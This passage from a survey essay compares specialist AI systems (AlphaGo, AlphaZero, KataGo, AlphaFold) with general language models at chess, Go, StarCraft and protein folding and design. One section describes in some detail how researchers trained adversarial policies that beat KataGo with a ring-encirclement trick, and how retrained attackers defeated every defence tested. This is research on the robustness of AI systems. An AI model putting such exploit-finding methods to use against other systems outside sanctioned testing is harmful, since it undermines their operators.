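The policy network gives A a higher probability than B, but B has done better so far, so the next simulation tries B. Suppose it reaches a new position that looks bad, with a value of −0.40. The average for B falls to (5 × 0.20 − 0.40) / 6 = 0.10. With 17 simulations in total, A now scores 0.29 and B 0.28, so the search goes back to A. Move C has the largest bonus because the search has tried it only once, but that result was poor. If the search keeps choosing other moves, C's bonus will grow with √N until the search tries C again.

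AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one game that a small, fast policy played to the end from that position. When its time ran out, it played the move it had simulated most often, because a single lucky result can inflate a move's average value but hardly changes the number of simulations. DeepMind also found that the policy network trained only on human games guided the search better than the stronger self-play version. It attributed this to people considering a wider range of promising moves.

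AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Against Fan Hui it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. These wins refuted the long forecasts. They also refuted Johnson's signature claim, since AlphaGo could do nothing but play Go. AlphaGo searched on every move, so its wins did not refute the claim that a network needs search to beat the best players.

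### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without any human games, starting from almost random play. It used one network with two outputs, a policy and a value, and ran 1,600 simulations for every move of its self-play games. DeepMind trained the policy to match the share of simulations each move had received, and the value to predict the eventual winner. Search chose slightly better moves than the network did alone, so training on the search results improved the network, which in turn improved the next round of searches. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

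AlphaZero applied the same training method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In results published in 2018, it played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, which still had a hand-written evaluation function, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each finished player was still a specialist.

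DeepMind described the learning as starting from a blank slate. Marcus objected in 2018 that this was overstated, because people had built in the tree search and the rules of each game. He was right, and this matters for any claim about networks alone, because the networks in these systems play well without search but considerably worse than with it. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, is now among the strongest in the world.

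### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go engine of the AlphaZero type, and it is much stronger than any person. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that much weaker players could beat it. They trained an attacking program by playing it only against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned what KataGo would do instead of what a good player would do. The training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

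Their first attack depended on a scoring rule. The attacker led KataGo to end the game before clearing away stones that human players would have counted as dead, so KataGo lost under the strict computer rules. Go players objected that this was a technicality, and the attack worked poorly when KataGo searched deeply.

In the second attack, which did not depend on a scoring rule, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a strength well beyond any human's, and about 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without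 computer help during play.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it. For the third, they trained a Go engine that used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. Some of these engines stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended engine, mostly with new forms of the ring attack. Since the transformer engine was vulnerable too, the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks.

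KataGo's weights do not change between games, and it kept losing to the ring trick. A professional who lost to it once would look out for it in the next game. One could still object that the test was unfair to KataGo, because nobody has ever trained for millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and such training might reveal weaknesses in people too.

Despite these results, machines did beat the best human players under normal match conditions, which many people had expected to take decades. But the attacks show that the engines have not mastered Go, if mastery includes correctly judging any position an opponent can bring about. OpenAI Five had the same kind of weakness at Dota 2. A high rating measures an engine's results against the opponents it has met, and may be a poor guide to how it will do against one who is looking for its weaknesses.

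### General models at chess

Chess is a convenient test of language models because people record games as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", and a great many are available online. In 2020 David Noever and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 2.8 million games. The model produced recognizable openings and plausible moves, but needed a filter to remove illegal ones.

Chess ratings make later progress easier to follow. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points, which is 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so two ratings are comparable only if they come from the same pool of opponents. The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rates language models on the scale used by Lichess, a chess site, by having them play each other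 and engines with known Lichess ratings. On each turn, the model gets the position and the moves so far, and replies with one move. If the move is illegal, it gets a second try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The table shows selected models, with the reasoning setting where the site gives one.

| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |
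| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 33 to 262 | 83 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 345 | 223 to 468 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 1963 | 1813 to 2112 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
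| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |

A program that picks legal moves at random has a rating of 400 on this scale, far above GPT-4. GPT-4's rating is so low because of the rule about illegal moves. Only 87% of its first attempts were legal, and if its second attempts were no better, it would have lost about half its games under that rule within 40 moves.

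GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that continues text instead of chatting, is the strangest entry. It remains the best model on the site that doesn't write out reasoning before it answers, while the chat version of GPT-3.5 has a rating of −500. OpenAI researchers disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4's training data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, and the Instruct model may have had similar data. If so, the data alone doesn't explain its strength, since GPT-4 played terribly. Perhaps a model that continues text can use what it learned from game records more easily than one tuned for conversation.

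The next gains came with models that reason in writing before they answer. GPT-5.2 was rated 645 without reasoning and 1072 at a high reasoning setting. Part of this reasoning amounts to search, because the model lists candidate moves and the replies to them. The model is still playing unaided, since it writes all of this itself. More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, stayed between 378 and 523 at all four of its reasoning settings, well below the older GPT-5.4 at 1148. So a company's newer and generally more capable model can be much worse at chess, which suggests that chess strength depends heavily on what each model happened to be trained on.

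Google and its data-science site Kaggle popularized the subject with Game Arena, a platform where AI models play each other. It opened in August 2025 with a knockout tournament of eight models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said that the permanent ranking would instead rest on over a hundred matches between each pair of models. Chessdom quotes the organizers as saying that the models got only text, with no tools and no check that their moves were legal. A launch announcement reproduced in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said that models played "not very well atm". OpenAI's o3 won the final against Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In one game of the final, printed in The Spectator, o3 lost its queen on move 12 and Grok 4 blundered its own away four moves later. The magazine's columnist thought the openings made sense, presumably because the models had memorized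 them, and that serious errors came later. He still called the games a huge step forward from a couple of years before.

Academic tests from the same period found similar weaknesses. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a network trained to imitate human players rated around 1100, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random.

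By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's chess ranking, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, attributed their play to pattern recognition and "intuition", in contrast to Stockfish's calculation. Her evidence was that the models' written reasoning mentions ideas such as pawn structure and king safety, but that reasoning may not reflect how the models actually choose their moves.

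Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's November model, has the highest measured rating in late 2026, at 2243. The site estimates that this equals about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. The rating's uncertainty interval overlaps almost entirely with that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from February, so the top rating may not have risen in nine months. The drop in cost is clearer, from almost $4 a game to about 35 cents. GPT-6 Astra's rating of 1996 is more precise because it is based on many more games. Ratings also vary with the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro led another chess ranking in April 2026 with only 1869, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The developer of the Lichess-based site expects language models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting repeated mistakes.

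Even by the highest of these figures, language models are far from matching the specialists unaided, and the engines that Acher and Jézéquel's coding agents wrote were also far too weak. But any agent that can run Stockfish can already match the specialists by using it.

### General models at Go

Fewer people have tested language models at Go than at chess. Go has fewer game records on the internet, and its board has 361 points to track instead of 64 squares. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2025), Yichuan Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that mainstream language models had trouble reaching even a beginner's level. They fine-tuned a language model on Go knowledge mixed with general reasoning examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The resulting model, LoGos, explains its moves in ordinary language. They reported that it played on a par with human professionals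 and kept its general reasoning ability.

LoGos plays at professional strength, which is a long way below specialized engines such as AlphaGo Zero and KataGo. Its results suggest that a lack of Go training held general models back more than the design of language models did, as a lack of training on proteins did for Lu and Bau's chat model. LoGos plays unaided, but only after training that made it more specialized. The general models of 2026 have improved a great deal at chess without such training, but there is far less public evidence about how well they play Go.

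### Queen: a chess engine inside a language model

Another way to close the gap is to build the specialized system into the language model. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) did this at Princeton with a system called Queen, described in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They wanted a player that could explain its moves, which chess engines can't do. Queen joins a network from Leela Chess Zero, which plays at nearly superhuman level without search, to SmolLM3-3B, a small general language model with little or no chess training. New connecting layers let the language model use Leela's internal numbers for the position while it writes.

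First the team trained only these connecting layers and new symbols for the squares and pieces, using questions whose answers a program could check. The questions progressed from which piece stood on a given square to which pieces would attack a square after several more moves. Queen answered the easiest kind with 99.97% accuracy and the hardest with 96%. Next, the team fine-tuned the system on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. After this, it played at a rating of 1782.

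Queen then went through seven rounds of a process modelled on AlphaZero. In each round, Queen proposed three moves for a position and analysed the positions they led to. Another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on the explanations that passed a check by Stockfish. Queen thus learned to give in one step answers that had previously required a small search. Its rating rose to 2697, with one dip.

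| System | Rating in the Princeton tests |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster on Lichess | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unaided | 2071 |
| Queen's language model without Leela, after the first fine-tuning | 514 |

With a lead of 496 points, Queen should score about 95% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It should score only about 16% against its own internal network, a gap that Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of putting a network's knowledge into words.

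The 514 rating comes from an ablation in which the language model received the position as a written list of pieces instead of Leela's numbers. The team ran this test straight after the first fine-tuning, when the complete system was rated 1782, and never put the version without Leela through the seven rounds. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) attributes 2,183 points to Leela by subtracting 514 from the final rating of 2697, but this compares two different stages of training. The fair comparison is with 1782, a gap of about 1,270 points. That gap is a minimum, because 514 is the rating a player gets in this test for losing all 32 games. A version that kept Leela but skipped the question training also received 514, so Leela's numbers were of no use to the language model without that training.

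The low score shows that this small model could not learn chess from a few thousand explanations and the question training alone. It is weak evidence about language models in general, since Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 2000 without a built-in engine.

The ratings are rough. Each system played four games against each of eight engines, and none against people. Novaknown points out that the Princeton team gave no margins of error and set the scale using the known strength of Leela networks. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 2071 here but 1587 on the Lichess-based website, at the same reasoning setting. Part of the difference must come from the different scales and formats, so comparing ratings from separate tests is risky.

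To check whether Queen merely repeats Leela's choice, the team collected 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. Queen chose Leela's move in 46% of them. The team took this as a sign that Queen uses Leela's knowledge to make its own choices. That is plausible, but an imperfect copy of Leela would also disagree with it most often where several moves are almost equally good.

Queen belongs among the attempts to match a specialist by using its tools, though it is a borderline case, like *Calpha*. The specialist is part of the network instead of a separate program, and the language model must learn to interpret it. Queen's success does not show that a general model can play grandmaster chess unaided, and Queen still falls short of the specialist it contains.

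### Writing the player instead of being it

The remaining route is for a model to write its own program. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, tested this with StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which players gather resources and command armies in real time. Nine language models each had one hour to write a program, or bot, that plays the game. They started with a skeleton that only mines resources, plus the source code of three simple demonstration bots and two standard code libraries. They could play practice games and study the records, but had no internet access. Each model did this five times, and every finished bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of which were competitive bots that people had written.

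GPT-6 Astra wrote the best bots, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7% of games. McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong opponents. The top three models began playing strong opponents early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37% overall after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

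The models' own code fell well short of the best specialist bots, but people have developed those bots over years, while each model had one hour. The models also had an advantage, because all the games took place on three two-player maps and real bot tournaments are harder. McPheeters did not test a longer time limit, so the 7% may reflect the one-hour limit as much as the models' ability.

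## What did AlphaFold solve, and can general models do it?

AlphaZero could make its own training data because a computer can play out a game of chess exactly. Nobody can simulate the folding of most proteins that exactly, so AlphaFold had to learn from structures measured in half a century of experiments. Serious attempts at the same problem with general models began only in late 2026. With databases to search, the best of them can often work out a protein's rough shape, but they are far behind AlphaFold on proteins that resemble nothing in the databases.

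### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, drawn from 20 common kinds. In a cell the chain folds into a particular shape, often within seconds, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1972, unravelled a protein in a test tube and found that it could refold correctly by itself. For such proteins the sequence alone must determine the shape, so a program should in principle be able to calculate the shape from the sequence.

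In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that even a modest protein chain has so many possible shapes that sampling them at random would take longer than the age of the universe. Experimenters can instead measure the shape of the folded protein, for example by passing X-rays through a crystal of it, but a single structure can take months or years.

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested, every two years, methods for predicting protein structures. The organizers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not published, or will soon work out. Teams submit predictions, which assessors compare with the measured structures. Because the structures are unpublished when teams submit their predictions, no team can look them up or train on them.

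CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts how many amino acids land close to their true positions:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. Suppose a predicted chain of 100 amino acids has 40 within 1 ångström, 60 within 2, 80 within 4 and 92 within 8. Its score is the average, (40 + 60 + 80 + 92) / 4 = 68. On a rough scale given by the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, random predictions score about 20, predictions with the right overall arrangement score about 50, and scores climb above 90 only when the fine details are right too. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers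 a score of about 90 comparable to an experiment.

On the hardest targets, those with no similar known structure to copy, the best team's median score stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median of 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 on all targets. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. The organizers declared the problem largely solved for single protein chains.

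### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for the sequences of related proteins, often thousands from many species, and lines them up so that matching positions fall in the same column. The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose position 20 has a positive charge and position 75 a negative one in most species, but both charges are reversed in a few. Evolution should produce this pattern if the two positions touch in the folded protein, because opposite charges attract and a change at one position favours a matching change at the other. Positions that vary together are therefore probably close together in space, even if they are far apart in the chain. When the databases contain measured structures of similar proteins, AlphaFold 2 can also use up to four of them as templates.

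The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. The first, the alignment table, has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The second, the pair table, has an entry for each pair of positions, where the network builds up an estimate of how the two lie relative to each other. In each of 48 blocks, the network updates the pair table with evidence from the alignment table about which positions vary together. The pair table then influences which positions the network compares when it next processes the alignment. Each block also applies the triangle updates mentioned earlier. An early guess about the shape can thus change how the network processes the sequences, and the result can correct the guess.

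The next part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and rotates each one over eight rounds. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. The pieces don't have to form a connected chain while they move, so the network can rearrange distant parts of the protein without moving everything in between. The module's calculations depend only on where the pieces are relative to each other, so rotating the whole protein doesn't change the answer.

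AlphaFold then feeds its result, including the predicted positions, back into the start of the network and runs everything again, normally three times. This is called recycling. For easy proteins, the network finds the structure early. For one hard CASP14 target, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging large parts of the structure through many layers before it found a good one. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for every amino acid in the finished structure, so biologists know which parts to trust.

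Only a quarter of the training examples were measured structures, and the rest were the earlier network's predictions. DeepMind also hid some letters in the alignments during training and had the network fill them in, much as a language model learns from text. Accuracy still depends heavily on having related sequences. It drops sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and hardly improves beyond about 100.

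AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a network can learn a relationship that physicists could not calculate in practice. But it is not evidence against Marcus's first concern, that deep learning needs a lot of data, because it learned from fifty years of laboratory results and enormous sequence databases.

### What AlphaFold's success left open

Biologists adopted the system quickly. DeepMind's database of predicted structures covers more than 200 million proteins (King 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and each other. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

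AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but its success leaves open whether it has learned the physics of folding. One way to find out is to test it on fold-switching proteins, which have more than one stable shape. Lauren Porter and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health did this with more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. Even for proteins whose two shapes were probably in the training data, the predictions included both shapes only 35% of the time. The models captured one of seven fold switchers outside the training data. Porter's team concluded that some of the successes came from memorized structures. According to Chemistry World, it also found that AlphaFold relied more on pattern recognition than on amino acid positions that evolved together. Brenda Rubenstein of Brown University welcomed the study but told the magazine that the models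 work well on many hard proteins, including some that her own team predicted.

In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems on altered proteins. They took an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP and replaced every amino acid that holds ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that ATP sticks to. The models still put ATP in its old place. The researchers then filled the binding pocket with a bulky amino acid, leaving hardly any room, and the models still tended to put ATP there, sometimes with physically impossible overlaps between atoms. A model that had learned the forces between atoms would have moved the molecule or shown much less confidence. These models seem instead to have matched the protein to a familiar enzyme and reproduced the position of its ATP.

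These tests don't show that structure predictors learn no physics. Inside ESMFold, a predictor that works from a single sequence without an alignment, the early layers pass chemical features such as electric charge, which influences how a chain folds, into the table of pairs. Later layers turn these features into distances and contacts. The most reasonable conclusion is that the networks learn regularities that physics produces, and that these are reliable for proteins similar to those that evolution and laboratories have supplied in quantity, but much less reliable for proteins altered in ways not found in nature.

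### General models try to fold

The simplest way to test a general model is to give it a protein's sequence and ask for the coordinates of its structure. Liu and colleagues, who built Calpha, a language model with an attached protein-folding head, did this with four chat models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They scored the predictions by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and usually exceeds 0.5 when two structures have the same overall fold. On 180 proteins of at most 300 amino acids, the chat models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224. A random walk, which generates a chain without using the sequence, scored 0.138 to 0.149, and ESMFold scored 0.750 to 0.902 on the same proteins. Without tools or special training, the general models could hardly fold proteins.

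General models do much better when they can write programs. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on targets from CASP16, the 2024 contest. Each agent had a fixed amount of time to predict the position of every atom. It could write and run code but not use any other neural network, which ruled out AlphaFold and its relatives. The agents could search databases of sequences and known structures in only one of the test's two versions.

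The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. On AlQuraishi's scale, 56.9 suggests a roughly correct arrangement on average, and 24.1 is only a little better than random. CASP16's answers became public before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so its training data could have included some of them. However, the low score without databases suggests that the model memorized few of them in usable detail.

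The average combines very different results for different kinds of protein. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on targets that had a close template, but their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's on targets for which the template search found nothing. The comparison with databases is the fairer one because AlphaFold 3 also uses alignments and templates. Biologists used ordinary software to model proteins on similar known structures long before deep learning, and the agents can evidently write such software and use it well. AlphaFold 2 became famous for something harder, which was predicting structures accurately without a template. The agents are far behind on such targets.

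Agents also struggled to recognize their own best work. When an agent had made two attempts at a protein, scoring them with Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, or with a traditional force field, a formula for the energy of a set of atoms, identified the better one little more often than chance. Unlike o3 with its contest programs or AlphaGo with its search, an agent folding a protein has no quick and reliable check on its work, so spending longer on the problem helps less. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people had totally underestimated coding agents at folding, which is fair if the comparison is with the chat models' near-random coordinates.

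### Which models have studied proteins?

General models differ greatly in how much they have learned about protein sequences. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (2026), Tu measured this using 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from 167 families of unknown function. None of the families has a solved structure or more than three papers about it, so a model could hardly have learned about them from ordinary text. He cut each protein at five points, gave the model everything before the cut, asked for the next ten amino acids and scored only the first. He repeated the test with each protein's letters shuffled. Shuffling keeps the proportions of the amino acids but destroys their order, so the difference between the two scores measures what the model has learned about real sequences.

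| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein language model | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein language model | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 9.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 0.9 |

A protein language model learns from protein sequences alone, the way an ordinary language model learns from text. Fable 5.2 named the right amino acid 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, and beat every open protein language model that Tu ran. The ability first appeared in Claude Opus 4.7. Tu found no sign of it in models from OpenAI or Google, or in seven open-weight models, even when he let some of them continue the raw sequence.

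His evidence that it comes from training data is indirect but strong. The Claude models did better on families with more known members, as protein language models do. They could also predict 56 proteins that became public only in August 2026 and had no earlier relative that shared half their sequence, so the models weren't reciting memorized entries. A model that had only read about proteins should do neither. The test doesn't show how Anthropic used the data or how much there was.

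Christopher Mungall and Marcin Joachimiak of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory repeated part of the test in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026). They also found an advantage for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but a smaller one. At a high reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 got 41% of the real sequences right, compared with 59% on the same questions in Tu's test. Mungall and Joachimiak suspected that their way of calling the models, which added extra text to the prompt, had lowered the scores.

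### Recall or reasoning?

In December 2026, Ouyang's LessWrong post *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* objected to claims that general models had made systems like AlphaFold obsolete. He pointed out that recent models have evidently trained on large amounts of biological data, which makes it hard to tell what they work out from what they remember. Months earlier, he had asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to fold proteins the way a human expert might and watched its reasoning for signs of memorization. He concluded that the models recall rather than reason.

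"Recall" can mean that a model remembers the structure of the protein in the question, or that it knows what proteins of that family generally look like and applies this to a new member. Remembering the exact structure would be cheating in a test of folding. Applying knowledge of the family is close to what AlphaFold does, as the ATP experiment showed, and people still find AlphaFold useful. If general models use only this second kind of recall, the advantage of specialized systems is that they do it far more accurately.

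Mungall and Joachimiak's other tests help tell these apart. They took 12 proteins whose structures came out in August 2026 or later and had no close match among earlier ones, and asked three models, without tools, to predict which positions in each protein touch. Of the long-range contacts that Fable 5.2 predicted, 37% were correct, compared with 28% for Gemini 4 Neon, 19% for Opus 5.5 and about 2% by chance. Memory of these particular structures is unlikely to explain the results, though most of the sequences were already public and some had distant relatives with known structures.

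Fable 5.2's errors suggest that it recognizes a protein's family and fills in the typical shape, and that it relies only on general chemical patterns when it doesn't recognize the family. It placed 18 of 19 contacts correctly in an enzyme domain from a well-studied family, but none in a laboratory-designed protein or an unusual bacterial enzyme. It predicted local features, such as which stretches form spirals, about equally well in all three.

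Yet the models do more than match a sequence to a family. Mungall and Joachimiak took enzymes and changed one amino acid that each enzyme needs to work. They also made decoys with the same type of change at a harmless position. A model that only recognized the family would have called all of them active. Fable 5.2 called all 58 decoys active, but only 3 of the 58 damaged enzymes. It might have remembered which positions matter in the original protein, but it still had to find the change and work out its effect. Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition, but it differs from calculating a fold from physical principles, which neither the general models nor AlphaFold have been shown to do.

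### Designing new proteins

Protein design reverses the problem, starting with a desired shape or function and looking for a protein that has it. A common task is making a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, often as a step toward a drug. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington developed RFdiffusion, the leading specialized system for generating new protein shapes.

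OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 24, 2026) reports that the company's models could design protein structures and sequences with reasoning and general-purpose code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 was given the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small binders for them. For one target, it proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support them. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this rate with the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper.

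The two figures come from separate experiments with partly different targets. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 26 of the 35 successes were against two targets, IL-17A and VEGF-A, which the original RFdiffusion experiment did not include. The other nine were against the three targets that both teams tried. Every target had at least one success.

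In a second experiment the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and antibody fragments. Of 182 new sequences for the loops that grip a target, 70% still bound to it, as did 66% of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies. These rates are much higher because the starting protein already bound to its target. OpenAI also ran comparisons on computers:

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialized system |
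|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% (unreleased internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Place a small molecule in a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first task, so the lead there belongs to a model the public can't use. OpenAI acknowledged that memorization may have affected some of the benchmarks, and it listed other limitations. In the binder experiment, GPT-6.2 contributed the shapes, but a specialized model supplied the amino acid sequences and specialized tools screened the designs before laboratory testing. A general model therefore did not do the whole design. The models are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, which was AlphaFold's original task. Binding is also an early step and doesn't guarantee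 that a protein is stable, safe or biologically useful.

The binder experiment mixed the two routes described in the first section. GPT-6.2 used its own code to invent shapes, then depended on the specialists' tools to turn them into testable proteins. On the computer benchmarks, the models seem to have matched or beaten some specialists with their own code alone, but laboratory tests have yet to confirm the most impressive of those scores.

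Anthropic's results from three months earlier relied entirely on specialized tools. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed binders against 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound, two to three times the rate in OpenAI's experiment, though the targets differed. Claude directed open-source models to invent the proteins, which Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes as "expert-level orchestration", with a budget of up to $10,000 in computing per target.

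In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, the protein scientist Joe Horsman (2026) lists the specialized programs that Claude ran, among them RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN and ESMFold. He also points out that the prompt contained about 30,000 tokens (word pieces) of instructions on running a design project, including which tools to use, which scores to trust and which mistakes to avoid. He thinks perhaps a couple of thousand people could have written it. In his view, Claude's achievement was to make this expertise available to people who had not spent years acquiring it, while the specialized models did the difficult parts.

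The biologist Claus Wilke had wondered how Claude could do better than human protein engineers who had the same tools. In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026), he settled on an explanation from the biochemist Brandon Frenz, who said the main difference was that Claude scored its candidates with ESMFold2, a new structure predictor that few laboratories had adopted. The prompt had told Claude to do this. If Frenz is right, much of the credit goes to ESMFold2's makers and to whoever wrote that instruction. Nobody has published an ablation that gives Claude the same tools without the instruction.

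### Is a model trained on proteins still general?

If Claude can continue protein sequences because Anthropic trained it on them, one could call it a specialist with a chat interface rather than a general model that caught up with specialists. Some systems are plainly specialized, such as GPT-4b micro, a separate model for protein engineering that OpenAI described in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* (2025). Tetra-1, which the start-up SimpleX released in November 2026, is harder to classify because SimpleX calls it a language model but built it for biology. It takes in and produces both protein structures and text, and alternates between the two as it reasons. According to 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026), it did better than AlphaFold 3 and Claude Opus 5.5 on tests of unfamiliar structures and of proteins bound together.

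A general model must learn from broad material, and there is no reason to exclude proteins from it. GPT-4's training data included chess games, but that did not make it a chess program. Whether a model trained on proteins is still general depends on whether it does everything else as well as before and on how much of its design serves only proteins.

Calpha falls moderately short on both counts, since it depends on specialized parts and lost some general ability. It uses a borrowed piece of SimpleFold, and a protein language model prepares its input. With both, it reached a mean TM-score of 0.635 on CASP16 targets, below ESMFold's 0.762 but far above the chat models' scores. When the team replaced a small version of the pretrained folding piece with one that started from random weights, the score at the same point in training fell from 0.672 to 0.270. Calpha's accuracy on the test of general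 knowledge and reasoning dropped by seven points, or 25 more wrong answers out of 350. Protein tasks made up three quarters of the training mixture. When the team cut the general material from 25% to 15%, accuracy fell by another five points and folding did not improve.

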